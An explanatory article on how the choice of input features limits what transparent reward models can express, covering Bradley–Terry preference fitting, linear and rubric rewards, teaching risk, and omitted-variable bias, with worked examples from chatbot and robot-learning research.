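# How the choice of input features limits which values a transparent reward model can express

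## Reward models, features and transparency

A reward model is a function that scores outcomes, such as a chatbot's replies, so that developers can train or steer a system towards higher-scoring ones. It stands in for a goal that is hard to write down precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. Anyone can recognise a clean table, but it is difficult to define one as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A learning program can try to raise its score in a video game, but a conversation has no built-in score, so the reward model supplies one. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

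Most reward models are large neural networks containing millions of unnamed numbers. A transparent reward model computes its score from a short list of named measurements, with a formula that a person can read and use to recompute it.

### Learning a reward from choices

People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward for that movement by hand. For chatbots, people compare two replies to the same prompt.

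To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose reply a has a reward of 2.0 and reply b a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82, so raters should pick reply a about 82 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, which use the gap in points to estimate one player's chance of beating the other.

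Training infers the unknown rewards from the recorded choices. The algorithm adjusts r to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the rater in the example chose a, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater chose b, the penalty is 1.70, and the algorithm adjusts the two scores much more.

Only the differences between rewards matter in this procedure, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) says that such scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, so a reply scoring 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply scoring 2 on another. The training pairs also limit what the model can learn. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if every rejected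 reply is obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that a rater may weigh correctness against politeness and safety, but the dataset records only which reply the rater chose.

### Features and the linear reward

A feature is a measured property of an outcome that the model takes as input. A feature map, written φ, turns an outcome y into the list of its feature values, φ(y) = (φ₁(y), …, φₖ(y)). The linear reward multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

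r(y) = w·φ(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + … + wₖφₖ(y)

Linear reward models have a long history in robot learning. In apprenticeship learning, a method for inferring a reward from demonstrations, the designer assumes that some map φ reduces each state of the world to k numbers and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. *Show me what you want* (2023), on programming robot swarms by demonstration, states this assumption. The motive is practical. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) notes that the space of all possible reward functions is extremely large. With a fixed φ, the learner has only k weights to find, but any information φ does not record is lost before learning starts.

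*HelpSteer2* contains a working example for chatbots. Wang and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, had people rate replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The guidelines for the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023) define them plainly: correctness, for instance, means that the reply rests on facts, makes no mistakes and covers everything the instruction required. For training, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five into one reward:

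r = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Reply A is accurate and complete but rather stiff. Reply B is a friendly set of steps with one wrong quantity. This example uses invented ratings and the real weights.

| Feature | Weight | Reply A: rating → points | Reply B: rating → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 → 1.95 | 4 → 2.60 |
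| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 → 3.20 | 2 → 1.60 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 → 1.80 | 4 → 1.80 |
| Reward | | 6.95 | 6.00 |

Reply A wins by 0.95, and the table gives the whole reason. (Such a split would be rare in the actual data, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94.)

### Features, form and weights

Three separate design choices produced that result, and discussions of transparent models often run them together.

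The weights are the easiest part of a transparent reward model to see. If the weight on helpfulness is raised to 1.20 and the weight on correctness is lowered to 0.40, reply B wins by 7.40 to 7.00.

How the ratings are combined can matter just as much. In a sum, a gain in one rating can offset a loss in another. Under the original weights, two extra points of helpfulness add 1.30, which more than offsets the 0.80 lost with one point of correctness. A designer who dislikes that trade can instead write a rule, such as giving zero to any reply with a correctness rating below 3. A decision tree could check correctness first and consider helpfulness only for the replies that pass. Neither design uses weights, and reply B loses under both, however helpful it is.

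The choice of features also limits which values the reward can express. The raters for *HelpSteer2* scored complexity and verbosity, but the reward formula uses neither. Two replies with the same scores on the three ratings it does use get the same reward, even if one is five times as long.

Preference data usually determines only one of these choices, the feature weights. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) picked 13 features by hand, including factuality, readability and "too-long", and chose to combine them in a weighted sum. They then fitted the weights to raters' recorded preferences with logistic regression, which here is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. Those preferences could push a feature's weight towards zero but could not add a new feature.

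People who inspect a transparent model tend to look at its weights, which are what it displays. Weights can mislead even about the features that are present, because a reader cannot interpret a weight without knowing which other features the model includes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. If people at high risk are the ones who get vaccinated, and the model has no other sign of their risk, the vaccine will look harmful.

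### Two senses of transparent

Lipton also showed that "transparent" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every part of it, including every input, has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms. A reward model can be simulatable even if its inputs have no intuitive explanation, so whether a person can read the final formula is a separate question from whether they can see how each feature got its value.

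Anyone can measure a reply's length by counting words, but honesty can't be measured so simply. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a reward of the form w·c, a weighted sum of scores for ten named concepts, including honesty and verbosity. Their design is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. A neural network predicts the ten scores. It was trained on judgments by another neural network, OpenAI's GPT-4o, of which of two replies did better on each concept. A third network sets the weights, which vary with the prompt. A reader can see how many points honesty added to a reply's reward, but not what in the reply led to its honesty score.

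In experiments by Go and colleagues, a transparent reward model's performance depended on which language model scored its features. They had two language models score the same features, then used each resulting reward model to pick the best of 16 replies. A third language model compared each pick with a random reply from the same batch. On one dataset of conversations, the pick won 74% of the time when Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, had scored the features, and 81% when GPT-3.5 had. Picks by a conventional, unreadable reward model won 59% of the time. Both readable versions had the same list of features and the same form, so "factuality" evidently meant something a little different in each.

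Requiring every feature to be countable would be too strict. In *HelpSteer2*, the length of a reply in characters has a correlation of only 0.08 with its helpfulness, so the most readable measurement available captures almost nothing of what the raters cared about. Human judgement does better but is also imperfect. After much filtering, agreement between raters reached 0.79 for correctness and 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

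### Rubrics and scorecards

Two additive designs are in wide use. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each judged met or unmet, whose weighted total is the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a fast-growing family of training methods that work this way, usually with a language model as the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the total by the sum of the weights:

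r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ), where each c is 1 or 0

In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model wrote a new rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every medical or scientific question, so the features changed from prompt to prompt and no person chose them individually. A fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what particular questions required. Each criterion had a label, and the researchers set the weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a common error to avoid.

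A rubric with one criterion of each sort has a total weight of 2.9. A reply that meets only the essential criterion earns 1.0/2.9, or 0.34, and so does a reply that meets only the important and optional ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe this as a general weakness of adding points, since different patterns of met criteria can receive the same reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. That version performed best overall, but nobody can recompute its ratings by hand.

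Even where the sum is explicit, the stated weights may not match each criterion's actual influence. Some judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that this confidence varies a good deal by criterion. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of replies that truly meet it minus the average score of those that do not. The criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. With the open model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. If two criteria have equal weights, but one has a gain one standard deviation above the average and the other one standard deviation below, the first counts more than twice as much. There is no easy repair. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to equalise the gains, the share of reply groups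 in the correct order fell from 75% to 70%.

A rubric-based reward can be wrong because the judge misjudges a criterion or because the rubric leaves one out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures these faults separately. A better judge directly addresses only the first. On medical questions, the cheap judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. These figures don't measure whether the rubric included the right criteria.

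Lenders use a similar model called a scorecard, which adds up points for each of a few criteria. Germany's credit score, which uses twelve criteria, is an example. Lipton describes how the American company FICO fits logistic regression to ranges of values for features such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each range in effect carries a fixed number of points.

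Credit scorecards differ from reward models in that they are fit to repayment records to predict whether a borrower will default, rather than to raters' preferences between pairs of borrowers. They are relevant here because their designers had to decide which facts about a person to count, just as the author of a rubric has to choose its criteria.

### A value with no feature

A reward model cannot distinguish between two replies with the same input features, whether it uses a weighted formula, a decision tree or a rule. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father can no longer live alone and asks what she should do. One reply sets out the options and tells her which to take. Another sets out the same options equally well but leaves the decision to her. Raters give both replies a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The formula of Wang and colleagues then scores each reply at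 7.60, and changing the weights would still give them equal scores.

A user may care a great deal whether a reply leaves a decision to the person who has to live with it, but the reward model has no feature for this. A rater who shares her view might take a point off helpfulness when a reply makes the decision for her, and the value would then enter the reward as part of the helpfulness score. It is unclear how well a chatbot trained on thousands of such scores would reflect her preference, or whether anyone could tell from reading the formula.

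## Which preferences a given set of features can express

### The equal-features test

The two replies about the ageing father tied because all three of their ratings were equal. In general, if φ(a) = φ(b), then g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)) for any function g the model applies to its features. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 that a rater prefers a, however strongly raters actually prefer it. More comparisons would measure that preference more precisely, but the model still couldn't represent it.

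In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work out how this affects accuracy. They divide a reward model's avoidable error into error from information that the features discard and error from disagreement among raters that no single score can reconcile. Their smallest example has three replies and two yes-or-no features, with values (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Raters prefer the first reply to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. A model with only the first feature must give the first and third replies equal rewards, so it predicts an even split where raters favour the third by two to one. Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three replies, but no set of scores can match preferences that form a cycle. The best fit still gives all three the same reward, so the extra feature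 doesn't improve accuracy in this example.

Circles like this can arise when a dataset pools people who disagree. In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that finer features reduced the first part of the error and increased the second, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model can always ignore a new feature and fit exactly as well as before, so adding features doesn't remove preferences the model could already express, and any rise in the total must come from how the rewards are fitted.

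The test also depends on what counts as an outcome. Someone may enjoy a joke the first time and not the second, but features computed from one reply at a time have the same values both times. To express this preference, a designer would have to add a feature that records what the chatbot has already said. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a formal version of this problem, in which some preferences about how a program should behave cannot be written as a reward on the states of its environment.

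### The test for a weighted sum

A linear reward has to pass a stricter test. Since r(a) − r(b) = w·(φ(a) − φ(b)), a linear model can express a set of preferences only if a single w satisfies

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0 for every stated preference of a over b.

Suppose the only feature is length, and a user prefers a 200-word reply to both a 100-word reply and a 400-word one. The first preference requires a positive weight on length and the second a negative weight, so no weighted sum can rank the three replies correctly. A decision tree could, because the replies differ in length.

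Such a failure can be proved with Gordan's theorem (1873). It states that no weights w satisfy all the preferences exactly when some combination of the differences, with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Here the differences are +100 and −200 words, and twice the first plus the second is zero. A designer who finds such a combination can stop adjusting the weights. In this case, using the distance from 200 words as the feature solves the problem. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), on learning what people want from robots and cars, lists choosing the functional form as a separate difficulty from choosing features that are representative and expressive enough.

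How much does the linear form rule out? Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, consider restaurants described by features such as price and distance, which each diner weighs differently. Every pair of restaurants divides the possible weights into those that favour one and those that favour the other. With n restaurants there are N = n(n−1)/2 pairs, and with d features these divisions create at most

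2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. All the weights inside one region give the same ranking. For ten restaurants and three features, the formula allows at most 1,982 rankings out of 3,628,800. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for systems that suggest films or products: with a fixed number of features, the number of available rankings grows only as a power of the number of items, far more slowly than the number of possible rankings.

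The restriction disappears when there are few outcomes to rank. A linear model with 13 features, the number Go and colleagues used, can generally rank 14 replies in any order. A perfect fit to a handful of preferences is therefore weak evidence that the model's designer picked the right features.

Many rubrics also forbid negative weights. If reply a meets every criterion that reply b meets and one more, no set of non-negative weights can put b ahead. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested how much changing the weights can achieve under this restriction, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. A language model judged, two criteria at a time, which mattered more for the prompt, and a calculation turned its answers into weights. On six sets of paired replies, these weights picked the preferred reply 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal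 weights did, though the researchers tuned two settings separately for each set, which may overstate the gain. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.2%. Some of the remaining errors surely come from the judge or from noisy preference labels, and the experiment can't separate these from errors caused by missing criteria.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) made a similar comparison, holding the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found that neither of two other ways of combining the scores gave a consistent improvement. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined. The results conflict on whether reweighting is worthwhile, and even the favourable experiment found only modest gains.

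### When the features are present but the form fails

Two features cover everything mentioned in the preference "Jokes are welcome, except to someone grieving." The feature j is 1 if a reply contains a joke, and g is 1 if the user is grieving.

A cheerful user prefers the reply with a joke, which has features (1, 0), to the plain reply, which has (0, 0). The difference is (1, 0), so the weight on jokes must be positive. A grieving user prefers the plain reply, which now has features (0, 1), to the reply with a joke, which has (1, 1). Subtracting the plain reply's features from the joke's again gives (1, 0), so the same weight must be negative. The weight on g can't resolve this conflict, because g has the same value for both replies to a given user and cancels out.

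One repair is an interaction feature, a new feature made by multiplying two others. The product j × g is 1 only when a reply jokes with someone who is grieving. With a weight of 1 on j and −3 on the product, the model gets both cases right:

| User | Reply | j | g | j × g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Joke | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheerful | Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grieving | Joke | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
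| Grieving | Plain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other repair is to let the weights depend on the prompt, so that a joke adds 1 to the score for most users and subtracts 2 for someone grieving. In this example, both repairs give the same score, since j − 3(j × g) = (1 − 3g) × j. People can see interaction features on the feature list, but 13 features have 78 possible pairs, so the list grows quickly. Prompt-dependent weights are harder to inspect because designers usually have a neural network set them.

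Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model of this second kind, ArmoRM. It predicts ratings on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network sets their weights based on the prompt. The network can put most of the weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and almost none on it for a mathematics question. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a conventional model of the same size. Extra training data may account for part of that gap.

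ArmoRM's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If one of its objectives were "contains jokes", the network could reduce that weight to zero for a grieving user, so that a joke made no difference, but it could not make the joke count against the reply. For that, the model would need another objective on which the joke lowered the reply's score, such as "suits the user's mood". Wang, Xiong and colleagues had a similar problem with length. Most of their objectives favoured long replies, and non-negative weights could not undo that, so they had to subtract a verbosity penalty from each objective before combining them.

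*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that the weights people give to features depend on the two replies as well as on the prompt. This is psychologically plausible, but a model built this way could score the same reply differently depending on which reply it is compared with, and nobody could write down in advance what the model rewards.

In robotics, *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) adjusts each feature to suit the situation before the model adds the features up. A robot arm should stay away from a hot stove, but its distance from a cold one is irrelevant. The "calibrated feature" takes the distance and the state of the kitchen and returns an adjusted value, which ideally is the same at every distance when the stove is cold. People teach it by comparing two scenes and choosing the one in which the robot better respects that one feature.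 In simulations, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers also had 12 people teach the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil was. Six wanted roughly the same rule, and the other six described five variations on it. A single interaction feature written for everybody would have suited about half of them.

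All these repairs require the model to detect the context. The kitchen robot could do this because its state included the stove's temperature. If a chatbot's reward model can't detect that a user is grieving, the cheerful prompt and the sad one have the same feature values, and the original problem remains.

### Coarse categories

A relevant feature can also be too coarse. The criterion "under 200 words", for example, treats replies of 40 and 199 words as equal but separates replies of 199 and 201 words. It cannot express any preference between replies on the same side of the cutoff, and a trivial difference across the cutoff may decide the result.

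A reward model can tell apart at most as many replies as there are distinct combinations of feature values. The three ratings in the *HelpSteer2* formula, each from 0 to 4, allow 125 combinations. A rubric with seven yes-or-no criteria allows 128, and adding "partly" as a third verdict raises that to 2,187. Even so, good replies tend to get similar high scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which uses three verdicts, tells the language model that writes its rubrics to include criteria that still distinguish between replies once most explicit requirements are met. Without these criteria, every competent reply would get the same reward, and training could not improve the replies further.

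### Teaching risk

These tests give only a yes or no answer, but Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) proposed a measure of degree in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. They studied a teacher demonstrating a task to a learning program that has different, and often fewer, features. Their measure, called teaching risk, is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the true reward depends on differences that the learner's features don't capture.

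The true reward of a state s is w*·φ(s), where w* is a list of weights scaled to have length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) in place of φ(s), where A is a matrix that may delete some features or blend several into one. Two states look identical to the learner if the difference between their features, v, satisfies Av = 0. The set of all such differences is called the kernel of A. Teaching risk, written ρ, is the most reward that a hidden difference of length 1 can carry:

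ρ = the maximum of w*·v, over every v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

This equals the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel, the part of w* that lies in the hidden directions. The risk is 0 when hidden differences never affect the reward and 1 when only hidden differences affect it.

Take w* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length 1 because 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. When A deletes features, the hidden part of w* is simply the weights on those features:

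| Features deleted | Hidden part of w* | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third | (0, 0, 1/3) | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| First | (2/3, 0, 0) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| First and second | (2/3, 2/3, 0) | √(8/9) ≈ 0.94 |

The combined risk is the square root of the sum of the squared risks, so deleting two features with a risk of 0.67 each gives 0.94 rather than their sum, 1.33. A shorter list of features can also be harmless. Suppose the learner gets only two numbers, the third feature and the sum of the first two. It can't detect a rise in the first feature that a fall in the second cancels out, but the two have equal weights, so such a change doesn't affect the reward and the risk is 0.

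The same calculation applies to interactions. The joke model has a weight of 1 on j and −3 on j × g, so a learner with j but not j × g has a teaching risk of 3/√10, or about 0.95.

#### The bound on lost performance

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy π, let μ(π) be the expected total of every feature over time, with later steps counting for less. The true reward of the policy is then w*·μ(π). The learner tries to match the teacher's totals, as far as its own features reveal them. Suppose it gets within a distance ε. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues limits how far apart the true rewards of the two policies can be:

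gap < ε/σ + ρ × D

Here D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that the learner can fully see. (If A only deletes features, σ is 1.) The proof splits the difference between the two policies into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ and adds at most its length to the loss. The hidden part can be as long as D and adds at most ρ per unit of length. If D is 10 and the learner perfectly matches everything it sees, the loss is at most 3.3 when the third feature is missing and 9.4 when the first two are.

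A row of five cells illustrates the possible effect of the hidden part. From left to right, the cells are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling), and an agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at each step. The learner can detect only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has no effect on the reward, so the teaching risk is 1.

The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step on average. Its mirror image goes to the left-hand end and loses 0.75 per step. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so a learner that copies the best policy using only the features it observes may get the worst result. Haug and colleagues point out that the teacher can reduce the possible loss by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells,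 the learner may again pick the mirror image, but that loses only 0.25 per step.

#### When the best policy looks wrong

Proposition 1 is stronger. If ρ is greater than 0, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can build by weighting its own features.

This assumes that the achievable feature totals form a solid region with a smooth boundary, like a ball. On a ball, each direction of w has its own best point, so removing part of w* always moves the optimum. If the region has corners, one corner can be best for many different weights. Suppose replies can have any mixture of correctness and politeness, each from 0 to 1, and people value both. The achievable region is then a square, and its best corner is (1, 1). A learner that sees only correctness has positive teaching risk, but it still ranks the reply at (1, 1) joint first, tied with correct but rude ones.

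The assumption, which Haug and colleagues call technical, excludes problems with finitely many states and actions, such as their own grids, because the achievable totals in those problems form a shape with flat sides and corners. Theorem 1 doesn't need the assumption, so its bound on lost performance still holds for these problems.

### How far to trust the number

Teaching risk depends on the units of measurement. In the example with weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), suppose the designer records the third feature in units ten times as large. Its values shrink to a tenth, so its weight must be ten times as large to express the same preferences. After w* is scaled back to length 1, the risk of deleting that feature rises from 0.33 to 0.96, even though the preferences are the same. The bound still holds because D changes too, but ρ by itself is only useful for comparing features if they are on a sensible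 common scale.

The bound also describes a worst case. Haug and colleagues tested learners with random views of a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts. Many learners with fairly high risk still did well, and the researchers call their bound "overly conservative in general". Learners did best when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones. A long walk to a good cell they knew about then lost them little reward, so it mattered less that they were unaware of closer ones.

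The formula covers every mathematically possible hidden difference, including those that never occur. If the third feature always has the same value as the first, a learner that matches the first has matched both. Deleting the third then loses no information, but ρ is still 0.33. Helpfulness and correctness in *HelpSteer2* come close to this. Such a coincidence may not last once a system starts optimising the reward.

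### Choosing which feature to add

Haug and colleagues also used teaching risk, ρ, to choose which features to teach a learner. In each round, the teacher adds the available feature that reduces ρ the most, and the learner trains again. For w* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and a learner that starts with no features, adding either of the first two features lowers ρ from 1 to 0.75. Adding the other of those two lowers it to 0.33, and adding the third feature lowers it to 0.

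In 100 trials on large grids with 70 randomly generated features, this greedy method clearly beat adding features at random. A rival method did slightly better by simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature and keeping the best, but it took far longer and requires the teacher to know exactly how the learner learns. On a smaller grid with a few valuable cells and a few harmful ones, the greedy method usually began with one of those cells, as a sensible human teacher would.

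The method requires the teacher to already know w*. A teacher who knows the full reward and can add any feature could add the reward itself, which would reduce the risk to zero in one step. Haug and colleagues rule this out by allowing only a fixed set of features, since sensors cost money and human learners need features they can understand. The method can therefore help someone who knows what matters choose a short, readable list of features, but it can't uncover a value that nobody has thought of.

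### Features that the evaluator overlooks

A model that includes the right feature can learn the right weight for it only if the people giving feedback notice the feature too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when human feedback is enough to learn the right weights. In their theory, a person scores an outcome by adding up the features they believe it has, which may not be the features it actually has, with each feature weighted by how much they care about it.

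In one example, a child named Alice rates four stories on a scale that can go below zero. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Four scores are enough to solve for four weights. Stories 2 and 4 together give 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Without story 3, any weight on scariness would fit Alice's scores equally well. Background knowledge can fill such a gap. If we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, we can infer from the −1 for moral lessons that the weight on scariness is 1.

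Lang and Forré call a model of a person's beliefs complete when the feedback determines how that person would value every possible outcome. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that the model is complete if the true features of every possible outcome can be built by scaling and adding the features the person believed the rated outcomes to have. If nothing is known in advance about the person's weights, this condition is also necessary.

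The same arithmetic gives a more worrying result for computer code. A reviewer scores several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. The model has a feature for security flaws, and the reviewer would have objected strongly to the flaw if they had noticed it. But the scores don't reflect that objection, so a reward that gives points for security flaws fits them perfectly. A designer who assumed that the reviewer had seen the flaw would instead conclude, also wrongly, that the reviewer is indifferent to security, because the flawed program got the same score as a sound one.

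Adding one program with a flaw that the reviewer notices fixes the inference, even if the reviewer still misses the first flaw. This works only if the designer knows which flaw the reviewer noticed and which one they missed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody knows a person's beliefs that exactly. They prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. For future experiments, they suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. They say the hardest step is getting the AI model to miss what the person misses.

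## When a missing feature is mistaken for a listed one

When a reward model has no feature for something people value, raters still respond to that value, and the training algorithm usually attributes its effect on their choices to any listed feature that tends to change with it. The finished model may predict those choices quite well while giving a large weight to a feature that people don't care about or even dislike.

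### The omitted-variable formula

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Suppose people judge replies by length, x₁, and accuracy, x₂, both measured from their averages:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model includes only length. In the training data, accuracy tends to change with length, so x₂ = δx₁ + u. Here δ is the average change in accuracy per unit of length (the covariance of the two features divided by the variance of length), and u is the part of accuracy that length doesn't predict. Substituting gives

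r = (w₁ + δw₂)x₁ + w₂u

Because u is uncorrelated with length, a least-squares fit to people's ratings treats the last term as noise. With enough data it arrives at

fitted weight = w₁ + δw₂

Suppose every extra 100 words truly lowers a reply's rating by 0.2, because people would rather read less, and every point of accuracy raises it by 1. Thorough replies are usually longer, so in this dataset accuracy rises by 0.5 points per 100 words. If the model leaves out accuracy, the fitted weight on length is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = +0.3. Anyone who reads the formula will conclude that people like long replies, and collecting more ratings will make the estimate of 0.3 more precise without correcting it. The flu vaccine in Lipton's example looked harmful for the same reason. If the model has several other features, the omitted value's effect is spread over all those that help to predict it.

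With pairwise choices, the same calculation applies to the differences between two replies, but unexplained variation makes choices look more random, which pulls the weights in a Bradley–Terry model towards zero. If the unexplained difference in accuracy follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on length is about 0.25 instead of 0.3, which still has the wrong sign.

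On average, the wrong sign does no damage while length and accuracy keep the relationship they had in training. A reply that is one unit longer is then typically half a point more accurate, and people do prefer it by 0.3. If new replies gain δ′ points of accuracy per unit of length, an extra unit is truly worth w₁ + δ′w₂, and the model overestimates it by (δ − δ′)w₂:

| Accuracy gained per unit of length | True value of an extra unit | Value in the model | Error |
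|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as in training) | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 1.0 |

The third row describes padding, where a chatbot adds words without adding accuracy. The model can get individual comparisons wrong even when the average relationship holds. When two replies are equally accurate, it always picks the longer one, even though people would pick the shorter.

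An omission is easiest to notice when δ is 0. The fitted weight on length is then the correct −0.2, and people's preference for accuracy looks like random disagreement that the model can't predict. Leaving out accuracy gives a teaching risk of 0.98 whatever δ is, so the risk can't be used to predict which feature's weight will wrongly include the preference for accuracy.

### A push that the robot misread

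*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from being pushed. In the main example, a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from a person, but it does have one for the cup's distance from the table. Her push also happens to bring the cup nearer to the table, so the robot learns to keep cups close to the table.

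The standard learning rule makes this mistake inevitable. The robot adds up each feature over its planned path and over the path after the push, then adjusts its weights by the difference:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The weights are penalties, and α sets the size of each step. If a push lowers the total distance from the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the penalty for being far from the table rises by 0.2, whatever the reason for the push.

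To see how often pushes have such side effects, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these corrections. The researchers then analysed the recorded pushes with different feature sets, some of which included the feature the person meant to correct and some of which left it out. Even when that feature was missing, the pushes changed the listed features enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

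#### Estimating whether any feature explains the push

Their remedy compares each push with the smallest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. A person who pushes mostly sideways, and lowers the cup only slightly, has used far more force than lowering it required and probably wanted something else. The estimate is

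β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u lists the turning forces that the push applied at the arm's k joints, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared forces. The arm had seven joints. If ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u*‖² is 9, then β̂ is 3.5. If ‖u*‖² is only 3, it falls to 0.5.

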